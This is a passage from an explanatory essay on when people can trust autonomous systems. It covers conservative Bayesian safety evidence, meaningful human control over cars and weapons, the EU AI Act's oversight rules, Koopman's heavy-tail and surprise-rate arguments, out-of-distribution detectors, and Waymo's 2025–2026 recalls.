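Defenders can answer that people also die because of waiting. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the introduction of driverless cars and found that releasing them when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument is strong only if there is good evidence that the cars are safer, which a company cannot have until its cars have driven enough. Early failures may also delay the benefits. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, one involving Cruise and one in 2018 in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence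 and shut down both programmes.

### Combining the record with other evidence

Few engineers know nothing about a car's safety before it goes into service. They may have proved that its decisions meet certain rules, run it through millions of simulated journeys and tested it on a track. In Bayesian inference, they use this evidence to set an initial degree of confidence, then update it as operating experience comes in. But they can reach almost any conclusion they like by choosing a convenient starting point.

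Conservative Bayesian inference, which Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied to autonomous vehicles, tries to prevent this. Engineers state only what they can defend, for instance that they are 90% confident that a car's rate of fatal crashes is no higher than some very low figure. The method then considers every set of beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the one least favourable to the car. If θ is their initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p is the highest acceptable rate, their confidence after n miles without a fatal crash is at least

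θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

In this least favourable case, a good car has a rate of exactly ε and a bad car has a rate just above p, so the two are as hard as possible to tell apart.

Let p be the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, treating each fatal crash as one death, and let ε be a tenth of that. Engineers who begin 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is at most ε need about 76 million miles without a fatal crash to become 95% confident that the car is no more dangerous than average. If they begin 50% confident, they need about 300 million. Strong evidence from before deployment can therefore replace hundreds of millions of miles on the road. But engineers who begin 95% confident need no miles at all, so the question is then whether their initial confidence, θ, was justified. The method is conservative about everything the engineers leave unstated,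 but they supply θ themselves.

Simulation can make that initial confidence easier to defend. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a program to predict which starting conditions would make a simulated agent fail. A finished agent provides few examples of failure, so they also used failures from earlier in its training, when it was less competent. By focusing on conditions that looked dangerous, they typically found a failure with about 200 times fewer trials in a driving game and 3,100 times fewer with a simulated humanoid. They could also estimate the overall failure rate by giving less weight to conditions that appeared more often in the tests than in normal operation.

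The method works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. It also searches only the conditions the simulator can produce.

Developers can combine all this evidence in a safety case. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers build such a case and keep checking it against what happens in the field. They attach measurable indicators to the case's claims so that they can learn a claim is wrong before anyone gets hurt. For example, a safety case might claim that a robotaxi misses no more than one in 1,000 signals from traffic officers. If the fleet then misses three of its first 500, the claim is probably false, and the company can restrict the cars. Missed signals are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner.

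Waymo also relies on a safety case. It says that it judges whether each configuration is safe enough before release, and that its crash statistics don't establish this. It then uses the statistics to check whether its process for making that judgement works. This is a sensible way to handle software updates, because a process's record of producing safe versions is some evidence that the next version will be safe. The evidence is weaker when the next version works very differently or is used somewhere new.

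Field indicators also have gaps. A company can count missed signals from officers only if it anticipated that its cars would meet officers and someone or something notices the misses. A car that never detected an officer won't record that it ignored her. The company also usually chooses the indicators and decides how bad a result has to be before it stops the cars, even though stopping them costs it money.

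## The view that trust requires human control

Supporters of human control hold that people may depend on an autonomous system only if a person can approve, correct or stop what it does, and will answer for the result. At a robotaxi company, for example, someone has to decide when results are bad enough to stop the cars, and supporters think that trust depends on decisions like this one. They have a practical argument and a moral one, which support different kinds of control.

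### People and novelty

The practical argument is that people handle new situations better than machines do. A remote operator who sees a junction through a self-driving car's cameras will usually recognise a police officer, even one out of uniform and waving a torch. The operator can also guess that a fire engine parked across the road means the street ahead is closed.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives some evidence for this view in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). A deep-learning program had trouble identifying a school bus, a fire engine and a motor scooter in unusual positions. A bus on its side is rare in traffic, but such sights are typical of a battlefield. Cummings concluded that people still had to identify moving or unexpected targets.

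This argument depends on how good machines are, so it may not hold forever. Cummings says that if machines proved better than people at identifying such targets, armed forces would be obliged to use them. On city streets, Waymo's cars already injure fewer people per mile than average drivers. But the published record doesn't separate unfamiliar situations from ordinary ones, so people may still do better in unfamiliar situations.

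### Someone to answer for the result

The moral argument applies however well the machine performs. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly kills five people in a campaign where soldiers would have wrongly killed ten. The practical argument then favours the weapon. But the families of the five can still ask who decided that their relatives should die, and supporters of the moral argument think someone must be able to answer.

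Supporters of human control worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes serious harm and nobody deserves the blame. With an autonomous weapon, for example, the programmers didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't have foreseen the choice, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. The law can close part of this gap. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains that some kinds of liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, so a court can order a company to pay compensation. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A law that made commanders criminally responsible for whatever their weapons did would be unfair to some of them and hard for courts to enforce.

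Some critics go further and think it is wrong in principle to give a machine control over life and death, however advanced it is. The Holy See has taken this position. These critics would object even if a commander accepted full responsibility for the weapon.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but the phrase came into use without an agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to supply one that engineers could also apply to cars and other machines.

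A person can be present without having real control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has no information to base a decision on. Another operator may have plenty of information but misunderstand what the machine can do, or be unable to think clearly under the circumstances.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on the control that people have over their own actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process may not respond to reasons in someone with severe agoraphobia, who may see a good reason to go outside and help an injured person yet be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and propose two conditions that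 it must meet.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. To spell this out, they use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. For the robotaxi at the red light, this gives two tests:

- If an officer were waving the car on, it would detect her signal and go.
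- If no officer were waving it on, it would detect no such signal and wait.

If the car just follows the vehicle in front, it will behave correctly whenever an officer waves a whole queue through, so its record may look good. But it fails the second test, because it would also follow a driver who went through a red light. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar fault in an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background.

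The car must also respond to the purpose of the signal. The officer is waving traffic on to get people past safely, so the car should stop if someone is lying in the road beyond her. It doesn't have to share the priorities of a passenger who is late for work. On their account, an automated car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's personal interpretation of them.

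The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. This person needn't be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly by the time she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving.

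Suppose low sun hides the officer's raised palm from the car's cameras, and the car hits a paramedic. If the manager who approved the service knew that this could happen and accepted that she would have to answer for it, the collision traces back to her. But perhaps the engineers knew that low sun could hide the signal and assumed that remote operators would deal with it, while the operators accepted responsibility but believed that the cameras worked in any light. Then no single person had both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it, and they count it as a responsibility gap.

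A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. One of their examples is a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon responds to her reasons, and she is plainly guilty. Civilians nearby can blame her, but they have no reason to trust the weapon.

Tracking is also hard to demonstrate for unforeseen situations, because it depends on what the system would do in cases that nobody has tried. Showing that a car meets this condition requires the kinds of evidence that supporters of the other views collect, such as proofs and safety records. Tracing is easier to arrange. A manager can't foresee every situation, just as the drunk driver didn't know which pedestrian she would hit, but the manager can know that her cars will meet some unforeseen situations and what their fallback will be.

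### When people exercise control

People can exercise control at several points, and what happens if they do nothing differs from one to another.

| Form of control | If the person does nothing | Main weakness in an unforeseen situation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each act | The system doesn't act | There may be no time to decide |
| Supervision with a veto | The system goes ahead | The person has to notice the problem unprompted |
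| Remote assistance | The system waits, or uses its fallback | The system has to notice that it needs help |
| Earlier control through design, limits and the decision to deploy | The system acts within its limits | The limits may not suit a case nobody considered |

Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists that a person approve every attack shortly before it happens. This gives a person the most direct control, but a system that gets no answer does nothing, which isn't always safe. In Montgomery's imagined missile attack, the destroyer waited for permission and was lost.

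A veto lets the system act at machine speed, but the system then goes ahead unless someone objects in time. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and respond, according to Cummings, and a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres in that time. People who have been watching a reliable machine for hours may take much longer. Airlines reduce this difficulty by deciding beforehand when pilots should intervene. If two aircraft are about to collide, the pilots normally follow the automatic avoidance system, but a pilot may override it if, for example, the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously ignoring it.

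With remote assistance, the machine requests help, so a person doesn't have to watch it all the time. This suits a robotaxi that can wait safely while an operator studies the junction. It fails if the car misses the officer and detects no problem, because the car then sends no request. It may also fail if many cars need help at once. Suppose a power cut disables a city's traffic lights, 1,000 robotaxis request help, and 50 operators spend three minutes on each request. The last cars will wait nearly an hour.

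People can also control a system long before it acts. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep enough control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures, even if no one is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from a distance in time and space. Controllers can also change the system's surroundings, for example by giving driverless cars lanes without pedestrians or cyclists.

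But they doubt that current procedures ensure that commanders understand their weapons. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying one, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and how well its operators are trained. A signature on the right form doesn't show that the general could answer these questions. Van den Hoven has argued that pilots, too, should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check feasible.

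Earlier control can satisfy the moral argument if the person who makes the decision understands the system and accepts responsibility. It satisfies the practical argument much less well, because that argument relies on human judgement about unforeseen situations. An official who sets a drone's limits on Monday doesn't know what unexpected situations it will meet on Friday.

### What European law requires

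Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the stop control must bring the system to a safe state, not merely pause it, so a robot that froze while lifting a patient would not comply. The guide also recommends that overseers be able to override the system without asking a superior.

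The Act also requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it, and a critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

None of this is binding yet. Article 14 was due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The EU said that delays to technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, policing and critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products already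 covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 won't apply directly to most of the machines discussed so far. The Act excludes military systems. Cars and aircraft are in a group of products covered by their own safety laws, and the EU intends to add corresponding requirements to those laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A robotaxi company's oversight duties will therefore come from vehicle law.

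Article 14 fits the practical argument better than the moral one. It gives overseers information and a way to intervene, but it doesn't require any one person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, show that the 2021 proposal treated trustworthiness as risk management. It spread legal duties among providers, importers, distributors and users, and required users to suspend a system if they had reason to think it dangerous. They could all meet their duties without anyone meeting the tracing condition.

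### Certification in place of control

Cummings thinks control at the moment of use is often an illusion. In 1994, two American fighter pilots patrolling a no-fly zone in northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters didn't know. One investigation found 130 human errors. People were in control throughout, but they had little time, which tends to make people overlook relevant information.

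Her other example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates. Cummings argues that when the target is a building, people exercise the most meaningful control in approving the target, often days or weeks before the attack. The pilot mainly has to get the bomb to the right point in the sky while watching for enemy missiles. A Tomahawk cruise missile can do that job more accurately from over 1,000 miles away.

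She would therefore require human certification at two levels. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate and state under what conditions. Testers would separately establish that the weapon identifies such targets, responds to unexpected events and respects the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, to give them more reason to test properly.

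The embassy bombing also reveals a weakness in this proposal. The bomb went where its users had sent it, and the mistake was in approving the target, so a more accurate weapon would also have hit the embassy. Someone watching through a camera in the bomb might have noticed in time that it was heading for the wrong building. Cummings accepts that some weapons allow such late corrections, but she doubts that people can judge well in the few seconds available.

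Certification is also hardest to achieve in unforeseen situations. Cummings admits that engineers don't know how to test learned systems for possible errors, especially in conditions nobody foresaw, so she would keep people in charge of identifying moving and unexpected targets for now. Her proposal can replace human control at the moment of use mainly when the weapon is unlikely to meet anything unexpected, as when the target is a well-mapped bridge.

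Cummings disagrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven less than she appears to, because an official who certifies a weapon, understands its limits and accepts responsibility for its effects could satisfy their tracing condition. Her argument is mainly against people like Asaro, who want someone to approve each attack shortly before it happens. It is weaker against those who consider it wrong in itself for a machine to take a life, because their objection doesn't depend on test results.

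### Supervisors who take the blame

A person who has little control over a machine may still get the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that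 this explanation draws attention away from the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored a recurring blockage in the pipes.

Rules can make this outcome more likely. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft. If the pilot then fails to cope, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot still meets the standards. The certification covers the software but not its interaction with the pilot.

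A similar pattern appeared after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The safety driver had been looking down, and the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but the driver might face charges. Investigators later found that Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled whenever that software was driving.

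Elish writes about how Americans assign blame, not about who is legally liable, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard about it. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and they look as if they could have prevented it, as is the case for most robotaxi safety drivers.

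Elish's argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks adding a supervisor is enough. A supervisor who can't prevent failures doesn't make the machine safer, and may draw attention away from the people who ought to answer for it. Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that such a supervisor doesn't meet their definition of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. They also want evidence that drivers can do what a system expects of them before the law holds them to it. If a company gives a safety driver an impossible task, responsibility traces back to whoever designed the task.

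That is the right answer about who deserves the blame, but newspapers and police chiefs may not apply a philosopher's definition, and a company under investigation has an incentive to blame the driver. Better oversight tools would help, as would investigators who ask what the supervisor could see and how much time she had. A company could also name a senior manager who must answer for the whole system. But a manager who signs the approval without understanding it may also be blamed for failures he had little control over.

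### Limits on what people have to trust

McFarland tries to combine trust with control. He notes that talks on regulating autonomous weapons almost never mention relying on trust, although AI developers often describe the relationship they want between people and machines in terms of trust. He draws on research into how organisations are run, which offers two accounts of how trust and control are related. In one, they are substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee checks her work less. In the other, they support each other, for instance because clear rules make it easier for the manager to trust the employee. McFarland warns that lessons about people may not carry over to machines.

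He suggests that the law should set limits on what a system may do without prescribing how it keeps to them. Designers should then ensure that operators never have to trust the system beyond those limits. A 2021 summary of United Nations talks lists measures that could serve this purpose, including restrictions on where and for how long a weapon operates and a requirement that someone can deactivate it. Suppose the law confines an armed drone to a marked area for twenty minutes and requires it to stop on command. The commander still has to trust the drone to choose its route, but not to decide when the mission is over.

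A machine can keep to limits of area or time much more easily than limits that require it to recognise people, as with the rescue drone in the collapsed building. If the law merely forbids attacks on civilians and leaves compliance to an armed drone, the commander has to trust the drone with the gravest decision, which is whom to attack.

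## Whether a system can recognise and handle what it was not prepared for

An armed drone can obey a ban on attacking civilians only if its software recognises that the person below is a civilian. Runtime monitors, fallbacks and calls to a remote operator similarly depend on the system detecting that something is wrong. If a robotaxi detects nothing wrong, it drives on as usual and none of these safeguards takes effect.

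The views differ in how much they depend on the car recognising an unforeseen situation. Supporters of a measured safety record can mostly ignore this step, because a car that misses signs of trouble will crash more often and the record will include those crashes. Engineers who rely on proof need the car to detect when an assumption has failed. An operator who narrows a car's domain needs it to detect when it has left that domain, and people who rely on the car's values need it to recognise when those values apply.

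A system can also detect a problem but fail to respond adequately. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, describes how a robotaxi on a faster road might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down but not stop.

### Why fixing each surprise may not be enough

Developers improve a driving system largely by letting it drive, studying its failures and fixing them. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has argued since 2018 that this may never make the cars safe enough. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* attributes this to a heavy tail of surprises, meaning a very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

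Suppose that one city has ten kinds of hazard, and a car meets each kind once per million miles on average. Another city has 100,000 kinds, and a car meets each of them once per 10 billion miles. The total rate is the same in both:

10 × 10⁻⁶ = 100,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻⁵ per mile,

or one hazard every 100,000 miles. If all the hazards are equally harmful, the two cities start out equally dangerous.

Suppose engineers fix each kind of hazard the first time a car meets it, and the fix always works. The probability that a car hasn't met a particular hazard after M miles is e^(−λM). This is the same formula as for a record without failures, but λ is now the average number of times per mile that the car meets the hazard.

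After 10 million miles, the probability that a given hazard remains unfixed in the city with ten hazards is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so the engineers have almost certainly fixed them all. In the city with 100,000 hazards, the probability is e^(−0.001), or about 0.999. The engineers have fixed about 100 hazards there and about 99,900 remain, so the city is almost as dangerous as it was at the start.

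More driving removes the rare hazards slowly. After 271 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had covered by June 2026, about 97% of them would remain. Removing half would take 6.9 billion miles. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025), which opened an inquiry into Waymo, puts the company's total at just over 100 million miles in July 2025. Waymo therefore drove roughly 170 million miles in the following year, and at that pace 6.9 billion miles would take about 40 years. A fleet ten times as large would take about four years, though some of the hazards would have changed by then.

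Real streets have both common and rare hazards, and nobody knows how much of the risk comes from each. If rare hazards account for a small part of the risk, fixing failures one at a time will work well. If they account for a large part, a fleet will improve quickly while engineers fix the failures that common hazards cause, and then hardly improve at all.

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares the training data to a million lottery tickets, which probably won't include a grand prize. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile. He defines an edge case as a situation missing from the training data, even if it seems ordinary to people. Ice cream vans in winter are an edge case for a car whose training data includes them only in summer. On this definition, companies can't dismiss a failure by calling the situation rare.

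Koopman asks whether engineers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. That forecast is his judgement, and the calculation above doesn't establish it. The calculation also assumes that every kind of hazard needs its own fix, the assumption his opponents have most reason to attack.

### Counting the surprises that are left

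Engineers cannot count hazards that no car has met, but they can record how often new ones turn up. Koopman proposes this measure, the surprise arrival rate, in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). He takes the idea from software testing, where teams have long used the number of new bugs they find each week to estimate how many remain.

In the city with ten hazards, surprises arrive about once every 100,000 miles at first and then practically stop. In the city with 100,000, they still arrive about once every 100,000 miles after 10 million miles of driving. For any mixture of hazards, the expected rate of new surprises after M miles is

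Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢM),

which adds up the rates of all the hazards, each multiplied by the probability that no car has met it yet. It is therefore also the rate at which cars will run into whatever remains.

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this quantity in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Engineers count the kinds of hazard that the fleet has met exactly once and divide by the miles driven. In the city with 100,000 hazards, the fleet has met about 100, nearly all of them only once, so the estimate is about 100 divided by 10 million miles, or one per 100,000 miles. In the city with ten, the fleet has met almost every hazard several times, so the estimate is close to zero. The method works only if the company keeps logging a hazard after fixing it.

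Koopman wants to count gaps in the requirements and mistakes about the outside world as surprises, but not ordinary bugs, where engineers knew what the car should do and built it wrongly. Safety driver takeovers are useful raw data, but someone has to examine each one because many will have causes other than surprises. If the rate of surprises rises, the software may have got worse or the streets may have changed.

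The rate also depends on how thoroughly a company looks for surprises. Koopman wants companies to investigate near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm, since a company that looks only at crashes will record few surprises and appear to be doing well. A simple count also gives the same weight to braking for a plastic bag as to failing to see a child, so a company deciding whether to expand would need to weight surprises by how badly they could have ended.

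### How software detects unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also build a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving. The simplest one uses the confidence of the neural network that identifies objects. For each category it knows, the network computes a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Suppose the categories are pedestrian, pole and stop sign, and an ordinary pedestrian gets scores of 6, 2 and 1. The formula gives a probability of about 98% for "pedestrian". An object that resembles none of the three might get scores of −4, −8 and −9. The formula again gives about 98% for "pedestrian", because it depends only on the differences between the scores. The network has no output for "none of these", so it can assign a high probability to one of its categories even when the object is of a kind it was not trained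 on. Koopman likewise warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident when it acts on edge cases.

Better detectors use information that softmax discards. One kind takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, which is about 6 for the pedestrian and −4 for the strange object, and raises an alarm when the result is low. Another kind compares the input with the training data. Koopman gives the example of data from dry and wet days, which form two clusters. A damp road after rain falls between the clusters and a flooded road falls far outside both, so a detector that measures the distance to the nearest cluster can flag either. Engineers can also train several networks separately and raise an alarm when the networks disagree, although networks trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

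All of these detectors need a threshold, and a threshold that catches more unfamiliar inputs also produces more false alarms. Researchers commonly set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report how many unfamiliar ones also pass. This setting is convenient for comparing methods but far too sensitive for a car. If a detector checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, it gives a false alarm every two seconds on average.

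An invented example illustrates the drawback of a stricter threshold. The detector's scores for familiar images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for unfamiliar images follow the same curve, but with a mean of 3.

| False alarms among familiar images | At ten images a second | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | One every two seconds | 9% |
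| 0.003% | About one an hour | 85% |

A detector that scores well by the research convention would therefore miss most unfamiliar images if it were set to a false-alarm rate that passengers might tolerate. Real systems can do better by requiring several alarms in a row, since an unfamiliar object usually stays in view for more than one image. Engineers can also make the response to an alarm milder, because many more false alarms are acceptable if the car slows slightly than if it stops in the road.

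### Familiar things in new combinations

A detector is most likely to work on a new kind of object, or on an ordinary one that looks very different from the training data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or around construction zones. Once engineers know about such a gap, they can collect the missing images.

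A new combination of familiar things is much harder to detect. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross and then go. If the person is holding the pole up, they are probably a construction worker, and the car has to wait until they turn the sign round to "slow". Any good set of training data will include the person, the pole and the sign. A student wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it is another such combination, and here the car should ignore the sign.

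The detector may lack the information to tell these scenes apart. It usually works on the network's internal summary of the image, and training teaches the network to keep the details that mattered in the training data. If every stop sign in the data stood on a fixed pole, training did not reward the network for recording whether the pole touches the ground. The worker and the pedestrian may then produce nearly the same summary, well inside a familiar cluster.

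Engineers also cannot solve the problem by flagging every new combination of objects. A thousand kinds of object can form about 166 million groups of three, so a car meets new combinations on nearly every street. A red van, a bakery and a man with a ladder may never have appeared together before, but the car can drive past them normally. A useful detector would flag only the combinations that change what the car should do, and identifying those is much of the difficulty of driving.

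### Waymo's recalls

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars several times because they mishandled situations they were not prepared for. These recalls required a software change and a filing with NHTSA, and no car had to return to a workshop. They provide evidence about whether the cars recognise such situations and whether fixes work.

| Problem | Date of recall | Vehicles | What followed |
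|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | More incidents, and a new NHTSA inquiry |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | More cars entered closed lanes in October and November |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips while it worked on a remedy |
| Moving off against an officer's signal | November 2026 | 4,488 | Waymo had already updated the software |

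Press reports differ on some of these numbers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for the November recalls, which cover the same fleet, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871, which matches the June recall and probably comes from it.

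In its filing for the school-bus recall, Waymo reported that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had received the update, but NHTSA's later inquiry covers 2,895. FinanzNachrichten's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives 2,895 as the number of affected vehicles that Waymo had updated. The reason for the difference is unclear.

#### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why some of its cars stopped and then set off again too early. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus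 as being in the way and drive it on to clear the road.

The update brought two sensible rules into conflict, waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way, so a detector of strange objects would have had nothing to find. By Koopman's test this may even be a bug, because Waymo's engineers knew what the car should do. But the update passed their checks before release, and they traced the cause only in October, after cars on public roads had been passing buses more often.

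Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by 5 December the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes and Atlanta's public schools knew of six, and that Austin had issued its twentieth citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

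NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

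The fact that most of the incidents happened after the fix is weaker evidence than it may seem. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year, so more incidents could have happened in the later period even if they had become much rarer per mile. The later incidents do show that the cars kept passing buses after the fix.

These failures may also have had other causes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by American accident investigators, describes a car that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The car had detected that it needed help, so the failure was in the human check.

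Koopman uses the school-bus problem to argue that new training doesn't always fix an edge case. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a network learns to drive directly from sensor data, because engineers may struggle to find training examples that remove an unwanted behaviour. He calls this speculation, and Waymo's explanation of the original fault doesn't depend on it. But if fixes often fail, the heavy-tail calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that every fix works the first time.

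#### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between the cones marking off a lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

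Waymo's remedy improved recognition and changed the priorities. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down unnecessarily does little harm, so engineers can tolerate more false alarms. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises a recall filing that lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo had restricted its freeway driving on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, so the last three incidents happened despite the restriction. Keeping cars away from closed lanes requires knowing where those lanes are.

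On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). The DMV also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway service everywhere else, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

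The 13 spring incidents occurred within 38 days, and the 11 autumn incidents within 40. These rates are similar but hard to compare, because the two recalls define the problem differently and the filings omit how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, but the DMV acted anyway because the cars were driving where construction workers expected no traffic.

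#### The officer at the junction

The recall over officers' signals followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's command once the officer was hidden from the sensors. It identified no other collision with this cause.

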